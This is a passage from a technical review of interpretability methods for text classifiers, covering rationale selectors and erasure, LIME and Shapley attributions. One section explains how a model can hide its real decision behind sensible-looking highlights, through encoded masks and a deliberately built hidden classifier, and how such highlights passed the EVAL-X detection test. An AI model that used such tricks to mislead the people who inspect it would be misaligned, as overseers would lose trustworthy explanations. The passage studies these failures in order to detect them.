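| The same with the third player | 86.16 | 85.67 | 79.40 |

The introspective selector came within half a point of full-text accuracy, but almost a third of the words it picked were about something other than appearance. A code would produce this combination of higher accuracy and less relevant words. Adding the third player brought precision back up to 85.67% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The third player made little difference to the original selector at 10%, though it raised recall at 20%.

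But the third player did not get all the evidence into the rationale. On reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, a network could predict the label with 85.8% accuracy from the words that the introspective selector left out. With the third player, this fell to 73.6%, still far above the 50% expected by chance. Two human evaluators read reviews with the rationales blanked out. They judged 54.0% of the reviews impossible to classify when the rationales came from the introspective selector with the third player, against 43.5% for the original method. On the AskUbuntu questions, the 20% of the text that the original selector chose gave a mean average precision of 43.64%, less than the 47.84% from the text it left out. With the third player, the chosen text gave 48.58% and the remaining text 46.13%.

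Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently proposed a similar game in 2018 to find personal attacks in social media posts. The three conditions are also used outside selectors. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses decisions of the European Court of Human Rights to evaluate a post hoc method that searches for a mask that meets the same conditions.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

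In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a wider class of failures called Trojan explanations, in which a highlight carries information in a way that its readers don't expect. The selector can encode a class in the mask alone, as with the first and last words, or in an arbitrary property of the selected tokens, such as commas for one class and periods for another. It can also signal a class by leaving out the evidence for all the others.

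To see whether masks carry such information, they trained a recurrent network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.00 | 59.70 | 62.80 | 52.22 |
| News topics | 25.00 | 41.40 | 42.40 | 35.35 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.00 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
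| Results of medical trials | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |

On the film reviews, the mask predicted the decision much better for the jointly trained model than for FRESH, which trains its parts separately. On the medical trials, it was the other way round. Jacovi and Goldberg say the test doesn't prove that any predictor used this information, only that nothing guarantees it didn't. A mask can also predict the decision for innocent reasons. It has as many entries as the text has tokens, so it reveals the text's length, and reviewers may tend to put criticism near the end.

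A second test, with a better control, predicted the decision from each highlight's length and its numbers of punctuation marks and capital letters. On the film reviews, this gave 57.83% accuracy for the method of Lei and colleagues and 52.46% for FRESH, against 51.22% from the same counts in the full text. The counts were thus somewhat more predictive of the decision when taken from the highlights of Lei and colleagues' method than from the full reviews.

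In the other failure, the dominant selector, the selector decides the label itself and passes on words that ordinarily support it, without using a strange code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector classifies it as negative because "Iran" is common in the training data's negative reviews, but it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

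This can work even if "disappointed" is weak evidence. Suppose the word occurs in 60 negative reviews and in 40 positive ones, where it mostly appears as "not disappointed". If the selector passes it on only after classifying a review as negative, the predictor receives it almost only with negative labels and learns to treat it as near-certain evidence of a negative review. The highlighted word looks like a reasonable explanation, and the predictor does respond to it, but the selector classified the review as negative for a different reason. *Have We Learned to Explain?* describes a related problem in which a selector can use one feature to determine which others matter and then leave that feature out.

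Jacovi and Goldberg judge highlights by three uses. A user may want to dispute a decision, a developer may want to debug the model, and someone who doesn't know the answer may want advice on whether to trust the model. In the review about Iran, the highlighted word "disappointed" would mislead all three. The person disputing the decision would argue about that word. The developer would look for more training examples containing it and miss the bias about Iran. The person seeking advice would see a sensible word and trust the model more than they should.

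### A hidden classifier behind a sensible highlight

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build such a model on purpose:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full text. Nobody knows how it reaches its answers.
2. Add a selector that picks the first word if this classifier's answer is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
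3. Train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answer from the selected words.

The model should be as accurate as the best classifier that reads the whole input. As in any other model of this kind, the predictor's only input is the rationale. But the rationale depends entirely on the classifier hidden in the selector, so a person who reads it understands the prediction no better than they would with that classifier alone.

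The third player would penalize this version because the unselected text still contains the sentiment words. Zheng and colleagues answer that the selector can pass on all the relevant words together with the cue. This leaves no evidence for the third player, but the predictor can still rely on the cue alone. The fuller rationale also makes the problem harder to spot.

Their argument needs a small correction, because Yu and colleagues blank out the selected words rather than closing the gaps. The third player could therefore count the blanks at the start of the text and recover the same cue. The selector can avoid this by using common words as the cue. If a review contains several instances of "the" and several of "a", the selector can add one "the" to the rationale for positive and one "a" for negative. The third player sees an extra gap, but both words still appear in the remaining text.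 The third player therefore rules out rationales that leave evidence in the remaining text, but it doesn't ensure that the predictor uses the evidence in the rationale.

Zheng and colleagues then disguise the model. Their selector now picks the three words closest to a list of positive words if the hidden answer is positive, or to a list of negative words if it is negative. They also propose training a single network to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together. This network would look like any other rationale model, and its highlights would look sensible.

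*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives evidence that such highlights can pass a test. The study used EVAL-X, a method for detecting encoded labels in which a separately trained network predicts the label from the highlight. The researchers built highlights using only the model's predicted label and statistics on which tokens go with which label. On film reviews, the network reached 83.7% accuracy from ten tokens, so EVAL-X did not flag the highlights as encoding the label. The network could presumably use these tokens because they do go with the label, even though they were chosen to fit an answer the model had already given.

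The construction proves that the design alone doesn't make a model understandable, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden classifiers. To study trained selectors, Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story". People checked 100 of these changes and judged that 91 left the sentiment the same, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91. So one might expect the selector to pick the same words when the prediction stays the same.

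Among the word replacements that left the prediction the same, 33.5% changed the rationale of a HardKuma model (the design of Bastings and colleagues), and 22.6% changed that of a model trained by the original sampling method. For the sampling model, 78.3% of the selection changes occurred at the replaced word. For HardKuma, over 70% occurred at other words, often five or more words away. HardKuma was more accurate, at 47.3% on five classes compared with 43.3% for the sampling model. HardKuma may also be less unstable than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected whenever its mask value was above zero, so a tiny change in that value could count as a change in the rationale.

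They also tested whether people could predict the selector's behavior. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge saw ten examples of rationales before and after a word change. Each student then tried to tell the real pair of rationales from a mismatched one in 20 new cases. Together they got 45 of 80 right. Guessing would give 40 on average, and 45 or more about one time in six. The study is too small to rule out a modest understanding, but these students clearly hadn't learned much from ten examples. The perturbations and the user study show that people can't easily tell how a selector chooses words, which they would need to know to rule out a hidden classifier. Neither shows that a selector actually encodes answers.

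### Selecting before or after the prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the prediction first. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor classifies the full text, the selector looks for a highlight that supports this answer, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone. The selector cannot cause the answer, because the answer exists before it starts, and this removes both the dominant selector and codes that determine the prediction. The design also removes the loss of accuracy from predicting on selected text, which they count as a separate failure. On single-sentence sentiment, FRESH made 90% more errors than a comparable classifier that read the full text.

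The design guarantees that the highlight is sufficient for the answer, but many highlights may be sufficient. Jacovi and Goldberg note that "nice" in a long product review probably isn't useful evidence, even if the predictor can get the answer from it alone. To find more informative highlights, they ask why the model chose one class rather than another. A user picks the other class and a segment that seems to support it. If the predictor chooses that class from the segment alone, a search finds the shortest addition to the segment that restores the model's original answer.

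In one example, a model labeled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the model chose the correct label, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the title brought back the wrong one. This is useful to a developer because it shows how particular words change the output. But it describes how the model handles partial texts, and the prediction on the full text may have depended on other words as well.

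Zheng and colleagues disagree about the order. They want the selector to first collect the relevant evidence for every class, without favoring one, and the predictor to then weigh it. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg run the predictor on texts with missing words, which may be too unnatural for its answers to be meaningful. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to reduce this problem by including randomly highlighted texts in training.

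Both sides trace the failures to hidden decisions in the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that selecting first could work if the selector summarized the text without access to the task, but they knew of no such model, and Zheng and colleagues don't offer one. Until somebody builds one, predicting first has the stronger guarantee, although a highlight chosen after the prediction can only support the answer and can't have produced it.

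### Correlations that the selection creates

Degeneration can begin without any hidden classifier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace it to a mistake about probabilities. Suppose every review contains both a period and a comma, so neither says anything about the label. If the selector happens to pass on periods from positive reviews more often than from negative ones, a period becomes evidence for a positive label in the selected texts:

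P(positive | period) = 0.5, but P(positive | period, selector) > 0.5

The predictor learns from the selected texts, so it starts to treat periods as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for choosing periods from positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. This happens even if the original data has no misleading correlations. In one review of a beer whose appearance the drinker liked, the selector picked only a period.

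Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review with no reward for accuracy, then trained a predictor on these essentially random selections. It reached about 95% accuracy on beer aroma. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same selections, so they contained little sentiment. The 95% did not carry over to new reviews, because the predictor had largely memorized its training examples. The experiment shows that a predictor can give a selector favorable feedback on meaningless text during training, but not that the two develop a code that works on new texts.

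Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that searches each review for a segment that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats periods as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can fool it by picking a period from a negative one. Training pushes the predictor towards giving both labels equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker succeeded very often against ordinary models, but only about half the time against models trained with the remedy. Some of the successful attacks may have used real opinions, since a review that praises a beer's appearance can also complain about its taste. Liu and colleagues welcome such attacks, because a predictor of appearance should be neutral about taste.

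But the attacker might also select real evidence and teach the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate what would happen. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If the selector and the attacker both pick the phrase wherever they can, the predictor's confidence that it is positive settles at

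1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

With P₁ = 0.8 and P₂ = 0.2, this is 0.9. If the phrase is equally common in both classes, it is 0.75, so real evidence is still rewarded. The formula also gives 0.75 for a period that occurs in every review, if the selector uses it only for positive ones. By this calculation, the remedy makes codes less rewarding than real evidence but does not prevent them.

With 10% of the words selected, adding the attacker raised the F1 score against human-marked words from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. Each text result comes from a single random starting point, and earlier work found that such models can vary widely between runs. However, scores improved on all the beer and hotel datasets where Liu and colleagues added the attacker to the basic design.

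An earlier paper, *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), has a hostile selector called Morgana, a cooperative one called Merlin, and a classifier called Arthur, who may decline to answer. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) restates the main guarantee: if the best possible Arthur and Morgana can almost never disagree with Merlin, his features determine the label for almost all the data. A period that appears in texts of both classes fails this test, because Morgana can present it from a text of the wrong class. The 2022 paper contrasts this setup with one in which an adversary receives the leftover text, which pushes the selector to hand over all the features that could decide the class.

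A hostile selector thus discourages codes built from tokens or positions that both classes share. It would also weaken the "disappointed" trick, since that word occurs in positive reviews too. But a hostile selector doesn't help when a hidden classifier passes on a word that is typical of the class, because such a word is hard to find in texts of the other class.

None of this deals with misleading correlations already in the data. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, address these by training a selector, replacing the text it selects with text that fits the opposite label, and adding the altered reviews to the training data. They then train a new selector and repeat. If the first selector usually finds the right text, such as the sentence about smell for a smell rating, the altered reviews weaken the correlation between that rating and remarks about taste.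 They prove, in a simplified model, that the error rate falls with each round if it starts below a certain threshold. If it starts above the threshold, the process strengthens the misleading signal.

### Other objectives for the selector

The remedies so far mostly keep the basic objective of choosing text that has high mutual information with the label, and add something to it. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) instead scores a selection by how much the predictions change when the selected text is removed. Selecting "flat" from the beer review would gain nothing, because "deep ruby red" would still be there. For the same reason, a segment that merely correlates with the label scores no better than random noise as long as the real evidence stays in the text.

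In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues examine why mutual information gives a selector little reward for completing a rationale. If "superb acting" and "superb script" each reveal the correct label 90% of the time, with independent errors, together they provide about 0.74 bits of information about the label, only 0.21 more than either alone. To test this on real reviews, they replaced some of the human-marked words with random other words from the same review. Once about 60% of the marked words were in place, adding more reduced the predictor's error much more slowly.

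One proposed method trains the selector to maximize the length (norm) of the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected text. The predictor still learns to classify as before. The method is based on the idea that a trained network's weight matrices respond mainly to certain directions, which correspond to what the network has learned, so text that matches these directions produces a longer vector than unfamiliar text. In tests, the length kept growing as the marked words were restored, and grew faster towards the end.

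The table shows F1 scores against human-marked words, averaged over five runs, with about 15% of the text selected.

| Objective | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Mutual information with the attacker | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Vector length | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Vector length and mutual information | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

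The gains were larger with BERT, where the new objective raised the score for appearance from 25.2 to 49.9. These scores mainly show that the selector finds more of the evidence that people marked. The objective does not exclude codes, since a period may well produce a long vector too if the predictor has learned to treat it as positive. A vector's length reflects how strongly the encoder responds to a segment, but not which label the response favors or how the later steps use it.

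## Erasing input words and measuring the change

Researchers erase a word from a text and compare a trained classifier's prediction scores before and after. This method has no selector, a second network that decides which words the classifier receives, so no hidden code can reach the classifier through the choice of words.

### Importance as a relative change in loss

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measure the change with the loss S = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. If S′ is the loss after erasing a word, then

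importance = (S′ − S) / S

averaged over the texts that contain the word. Suppose erasing "superb" lowers P from 0.9 to 0.4. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.916, and the importance is 0.811 / 0.105, or about 7.7. In other words, the loss has grown by 7.7 times its original value.

The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give −7.7 here. But the paper's tables give useful words positive scores, so from here on a positive score means that a word is useful.

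Dividing by S makes the score depend on the classifier's initial confidence. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives an importance of 9.5, which is higher than the importance given by the much larger fall from 0.9 to 0.4. This matters when comparing networks, as Li and colleagues did on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has five sentiment classes. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards) and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. The table gives the importance of five words.

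| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.463 | 5.593 | 0.742 |
| worst | 7.739 | 4.698 | 0.967 |
| hated | 6.557 | 3.512 | 4.338 |
| disaster | 3.728 | 3.362 | 0.021 |
| love | 1.678 | 1.786 | 0.999 |

The order mostly matches accuracy, which was 52.6% for the bidirectional LSTM, 50.1% for the LSTM and 45.3% for the simple network. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help an LSTM focus on sentiment words. That is a claim about internal computation, and these scores can't establish it, because a network that is simply more confident would also get higher scores. To test the claim, somebody would have to look at the gates. (Li and colleagues also erased hidden units, though not to test this claim.)

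### Words whose removal helps

Some words have negative importance because the classifier does better without them. The lowest possible score is −1, when erasing the word removes the whole loss. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", "revelatory" scored −0.90 for the bidirectional LSTM. If the correct label had started at a probability of 0.2, erasing "revelatory" would have raised it to 0.85.

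Li and colleagues sorted such words into a few patterns. Some describe the plot rather than the film, like "shame" in a review of a film that evokes shame in its characters. Others mean the opposite of what they usually do, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Others appear in a wish ("i should be enjoying this"), in irony, or in a concession like the one about Michelle Williams. These patterns help developers find errors and learn which kinds of sentence to collect more of.

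The score uses the correct label, so when a prediction is wrong, the words with the most negative scores support the classifier's mistake. Someone who wants to explain the prediction itself should use the predicted label instead. In a two-class problem, this reverses the signs when the prediction is wrong.

### The fewest words that flip a decision

Erasing one word at a time reveals little about phrases, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the classifier's label. As with rationales, there are too many possible sets to try them all, so they kept the classifier fixed and trained a second network to choose the words. For each word, this network uses the classifier's representations to choose whether to remove it. The reward is 1/|D| if the label changes (0.5 for two removed words, 0.1 for ten) and zero otherwise. A penalty on switching between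 keeping and removing words encourages the network to remove whole phrases. Training uses the same REINFORCE estimate as the original rationale selector.

They applied this to hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The words erased for a memory network, which uses attention over words and sentences, were mostly about the right aspect. The search had to erase more words for a bidirectional LSTM and sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

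Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model, and it was more accurate on the rooms aspect, at 39.4% against the LSTM's 29.8%. But the search is only approximate, and because it uses the classifier's own representations, it may have had worse information to work with for the LSTM. If the erased passage is about the wrong aspect, the search may have failed, or it may have correctly found that a poor classifier relies on that passage.

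### Comparing hidden states instead of scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, erase a word and compare the network's final hidden states rather than its outputs. Their omission score for word i of sentence s is

omission(i, s) = 1 − cosine(h(s), h(s without word i))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the final state is (3, 4) for "the black dog is running" and (4, 3) for "the dog is running", the cosine is 24/25, so "black" has an omission score of 0.04.

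One study used a network with two recurrent parts that share their word vectors. One part predicts an image from its caption, and the other predicts the next word. Omission scores measured how much removing a word changed each part's representation of the sentence. For the image part, the scores were high for nouns, lower for adjectives and lower still for verbs. For the part that predicts words, the scores were spread more evenly, and prepositions and articles mattered relatively more. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score for the image part. With the full caption, the network retrieved a picture of a pizza on a plate. Without "pizza", it retrieved a picture of a table with dishes that looked like salad.

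The same word could also score differently depending on its grammatical role, which a fixed list of important words would miss. Several nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second half of a pair, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby". Word identity alone explained 48% of the variation in the image part's scores, and adding grammatical role and position explained more.

An omission score is closer to the model's internal computation than a change in output is, because it measures a change in the hidden state. But it reduces that change to one number, so it doesn't show which parts of the state changed or whether the next layer uses them. It also ignores the length of the state vector. If erasing a word changed the state from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the omission score would be 0, although a classifier that computes softmax(V h) from the state could become much more confident.

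### LIME: a simple model fitted to many erasures

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, erase many combinations of words and summarize the results with a small linear model. Their method, LIME, describes each altered text by a list z′ of zeros and ones that says which of the original words are still present. It then works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many words to keep, and which ones.
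2. Run the classifier on the altered text z to get its score f(z).
3. After many such draws, fit a linear model g(z′), which adds up one weight for each word that is present.

The fit minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original text x and an altered one. Altered texts closer to x, which have lost fewer words, count more, and the width σ sets how quickly a text's influence falls as D grows. LIME also gives nonzero weights to at most K words, to keep the explanation short.

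LIME exposed a flaw in a support vector machine that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier that relies on such words is unlikely to work outside the dataset.

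Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the original text. They propose measuring how well the linear model fits the altered texts and showing users the result. LIME draws the altered texts at random, so a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations.

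### Two redundant words and a negation

An imaginary classifier gives the phrase "a superb, brilliant film" a high positive score. Either word of praise is enough for that score, and adding the other does not raise it. The classifier also scores "not bad" correctly. The tables give its positive score for each combination of these words, with the rest of the input unchanged.

| Words present | Positive score |
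|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "superb" | 0.9 |
| "brilliant" | 0.9 |
| both | 0.9 |

| Words present | Positive score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.7 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let a word's importance be the fall in the positive score when it is erased. Erasing only "superb" or only "brilliant" doesn't change the score, so each word gets an importance of zero, although erasing both would lower the score to 0.5.

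In "not bad", erasing "not" lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.1, so its importance is 0.6. Erasing "bad" lowers the score to 0.5, so "bad" has an importance of 0.2 and counts as a positive word. This correctly describes the effect of erasing "bad" from the phrase. But a reader who sees "bad" highlighted as a reason for a positive prediction will probably think that the classifier handles the word incorrectly, when the positive effect comes from the two words together.

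Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe the same redundancy problem with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result stays 1 if somebody hides either value. Their solution is to consider every subset of the inputs and divide the total effect using the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to share a payoff among players. For n words, the value of word i is

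φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present. This is the same as adding the words one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the score changes when word i arrives.

Two words can be added in two orders. "Superb" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2, and "brilliant" also gets 0.2. "Not" changes the score by 0 when it comes first and by 0.6 when it comes after "bad", so its value is 0.3. "Bad" changes the score by −0.4 when it comes first and by 0.2 when it comes second, so its value is −0.1. In both phrases, the values add up to the difference between the score with both words and the score with neither.

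LIME's scores fall in between. If the sample contains all four versions of a phrase and each missing word halves a version's weight in the fit, the linear model gives "superb" and "brilliant" 0.13 each, "not" 0.4 and "bad" exactly 0.

| Method | "superb" | "brilliant" | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word erasure | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| LIME with these weights | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0 |
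| Shapley values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

"Bad" is positive, neutral or negative depending on the method, although the classifier and its scores are the same in every row. The methods differ in how much weight they give to a word's effect when the other word is missing. Single-word erasure gives it none, Shapley values give it the same weight as the effect when the other word is present, and LIME's width σ sets the weight between none and full.

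### What averaging over subsets hides

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, bring these methods together under the name SHAP. They consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each input feature. Only the Shapley values have three properties at once: they add up to the prediction, they are zero for missing features, and a feature's value never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values if an altered text with k of its n words has the weight

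(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier there. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen their weights by rule of thumb.

The theorem identifies the best single number for each word, given those properties. It doesn't show that one number per word is enough. Take three classifiers that all score 0.5 with neither word of praise and 0.9 with both:

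| | Either word is enough | Each word adds | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with one word | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Importance by erasing that word | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The classifiers have identical Shapley values, although they respond to a missing word in completely different ways. Only the simpler method, single-word erasure, distinguishes them here. Shapley values also can't distinguish a classifier that handles negation from one that treats "not" as a positive word. In the negation example, a classifier that scored 0.8 for "not" alone and 0.4 for "bad" alone, and simply added the two effects, would also have Shapley values of 0.3 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad".

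Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation splits the total effect into a contribution from each word alone and a contribution from each combination of words, called an interaction. "Not" contributes 0 alone, "bad" contributes −0.4, and the pair contributes 0.6. The Shapley value gives each word an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so "not" and "bad" each receive 0.3 from their interaction. For the two words of praise, the interaction is −0.4, because their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Once the shares are added to the words' own contributions, nobody can recover the interaction from the totals.

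One remedy is to report interactions separately, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does for large language models. The list gets long, since a 145-word review has 10,440 pairs, and phrases like "not very bad" require groups of three. Another remedy is to treat "not bad" as one unit. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users group words themselves. Study participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, which is evidence of plausibility. However, a user who groups "not bad" already suspects that the words work together, and may miss a combination that affects the classifier's prediction in a way the user doesn't expect.

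LIME's measure of fit can also help, because a user can tell from large errors that the weights leave something out, though not what it is. With the Shapley weights, the linear model for "not bad" predicts 0.8 for "not" alone and 0.4 for "bad" alone, but the actual scores are 0.5 and 0.1.

### Small subsets that are enough

Instead of scoring words, a search can look for a few words that preserve the decision of a fixed classifier. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call such a set a sufficient input subset. It has to keep the score at or above a threshold τ while everything else is masked. They find one in two stages:

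1. Starting from the full text, try masking each remaining word, and permanently mask the one that leaves the score highest. Repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches τ.

Carter and colleagues then mask the whole subset and search the rest of the text for another, repeating this until the remaining words score below the threshold τ. They prove that masking any single word of a subset lowers that subset's score below τ, and that masking all the subsets together changes the decision. They don't guarantee that each subset is the smallest possible.

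This handles both hard cases well. With τ = 0.6, the search returns two separate subsets for the film, "superb" and "brilliant", and one subset for the negation, "not bad". The smallest set whose removal flips the decision contains both words of praise for the film, but only one word, either "not" or "bad", for the negation. The subsets the search returns depend on the threshold, however. For the classifier in which each word adds 0.2, τ = 0.6 gives two subsets of one word and τ = 0.8 gives one subset of two.

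Carter and colleagues sometimes found several subsets of words in a single beer review that were each enough to keep the model's score above the threshold, including three in one review with a positive aroma prediction. When they instead kept the same number of words, choosing those ranked highest by LIME or single-word masking, the model's score often fell well below the threshold. The sentences that people had marked as about aroma also often failed to preserve the prediction.

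They also compared an LSTM with a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of neighboring words. Subsets of words that were enough for one network to make its prediction were usually not enough for the other. The convolutional network often needed only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", whereas the LSTM relied more on combinations like "complex aroma". The comparison required no access to the networks' hidden states. It shows which words each network responds to, but not how the network processes them.

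The search is slow. Masking a 145-word review one word at a time takes more than 10,000 runs of the classifier just to find the first subset, although many can run in parallel. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave several methods, including LIME, the same computing budget on six text datasets. Only their own method, which improves many candidate subsets in parallel through small changes, consistently outperformed random search (checking random subsets and keeping the best). Random search is therefore a serious competitor when the goal is a subset that scores well.

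### Optimizing a mask with gradients

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* replaces this word-by-word search with gradients. The method gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and blends its vector with that of a padding token, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long:

blended vector = λ · (word vector) + (1 − λ) · (padding vector)

A second version of the text swaps λ and 1 − λ, so that it keeps what the first one masks. The search then minimizes

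−log P(class | selected text) + log P(class | remaining text) + penalties

The penalties favor masks that select few words and vary smoothly between neighboring words. To add smoothness, each word's weight also spreads to its neighbors along a bell curve, and the search adjusts the width of each curve.

For the two words of praise, selecting only "superb" gives −log 0.9 + log 0.9 = 0, because "brilliant" is still in the remaining text. Selecting both gives −log 0.9 + log 0.5, or about −0.59. The search should therefore select both, unless the penalty for the extra word is larger than 0.59. Carter and colleagues' method would list the two words as separate pieces of evidence, whereas a single mask doesn't show that either word alone was enough for the prediction.

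The method was tested on film reviews with BERT. The first two columns compare its results with text that people marked, word by word and as whole passages. The other columns give the average drop in the score, which should be small when only the highest-ranked words are kept and large when those words are removed.

| Method | Marked words (F1) | Marked passages (F1) | Fall when kept alone | Fall when removed |
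|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask optimization | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Erasure | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Mask optimization agreed best with people, but Shapley values did clearly better on both measures of the classifier's behavior. The paper attributes this advantage to the close similarity between those measures and how Shapley values are computed. The smoothness penalty partly explains why masks agreed with people, who mark whole phrases. Optimizing a mask takes two to three minutes per text. Mask values between 0 and 1 also give the classifier blends of a word and a filler, which no real text contains.

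### What takes the place of an erased word

All these methods need a score for a text in which a word is "missing", but most classifiers have no way to represent a missing word. Researchers have to delete the word, put a special token or vector in its place, or substitute another word. Which of these they choose can change the explanation as much as the choice of method does.

Deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but almost any deletion would lower the positive score, so words without sentiment would look important. Deletions from a negative review would change the score little, so this method would miss the words that decided the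 label.

Replacing a word or punctuation mark with a special token can also give a misleading measure of its importance. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which has a positive score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the score to 0.890, although the comma has nothing to do with sentiment. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but a language model assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position.

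Both papers therefore use a language model to propose replacements and average the classifier's scores, weighted by how likely each replacement is:

score without word i = Σ p(replacement | other words) · f(text with replacement)

In Kim and colleagues' tests, this method gave words without sentiment an average importance of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when words were replaced by the padding token. The method was also slightly better at finding words whose replacement lowers the score, but that test favored it by drawing replacements from the same kind of language model that the method uses.

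Harbecke and Alt show how much a word's measured importance can depend on whether the word is deleted or replaced with sampled words. Their classifier correctly labeled "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. "Forced" had high importance only when it was replaced, because many of the sampled words, such as "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet", made the prediction positive. Deleting it left a sentence that was still plainly negative. Across whole datasets, the correlation between the two measures was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

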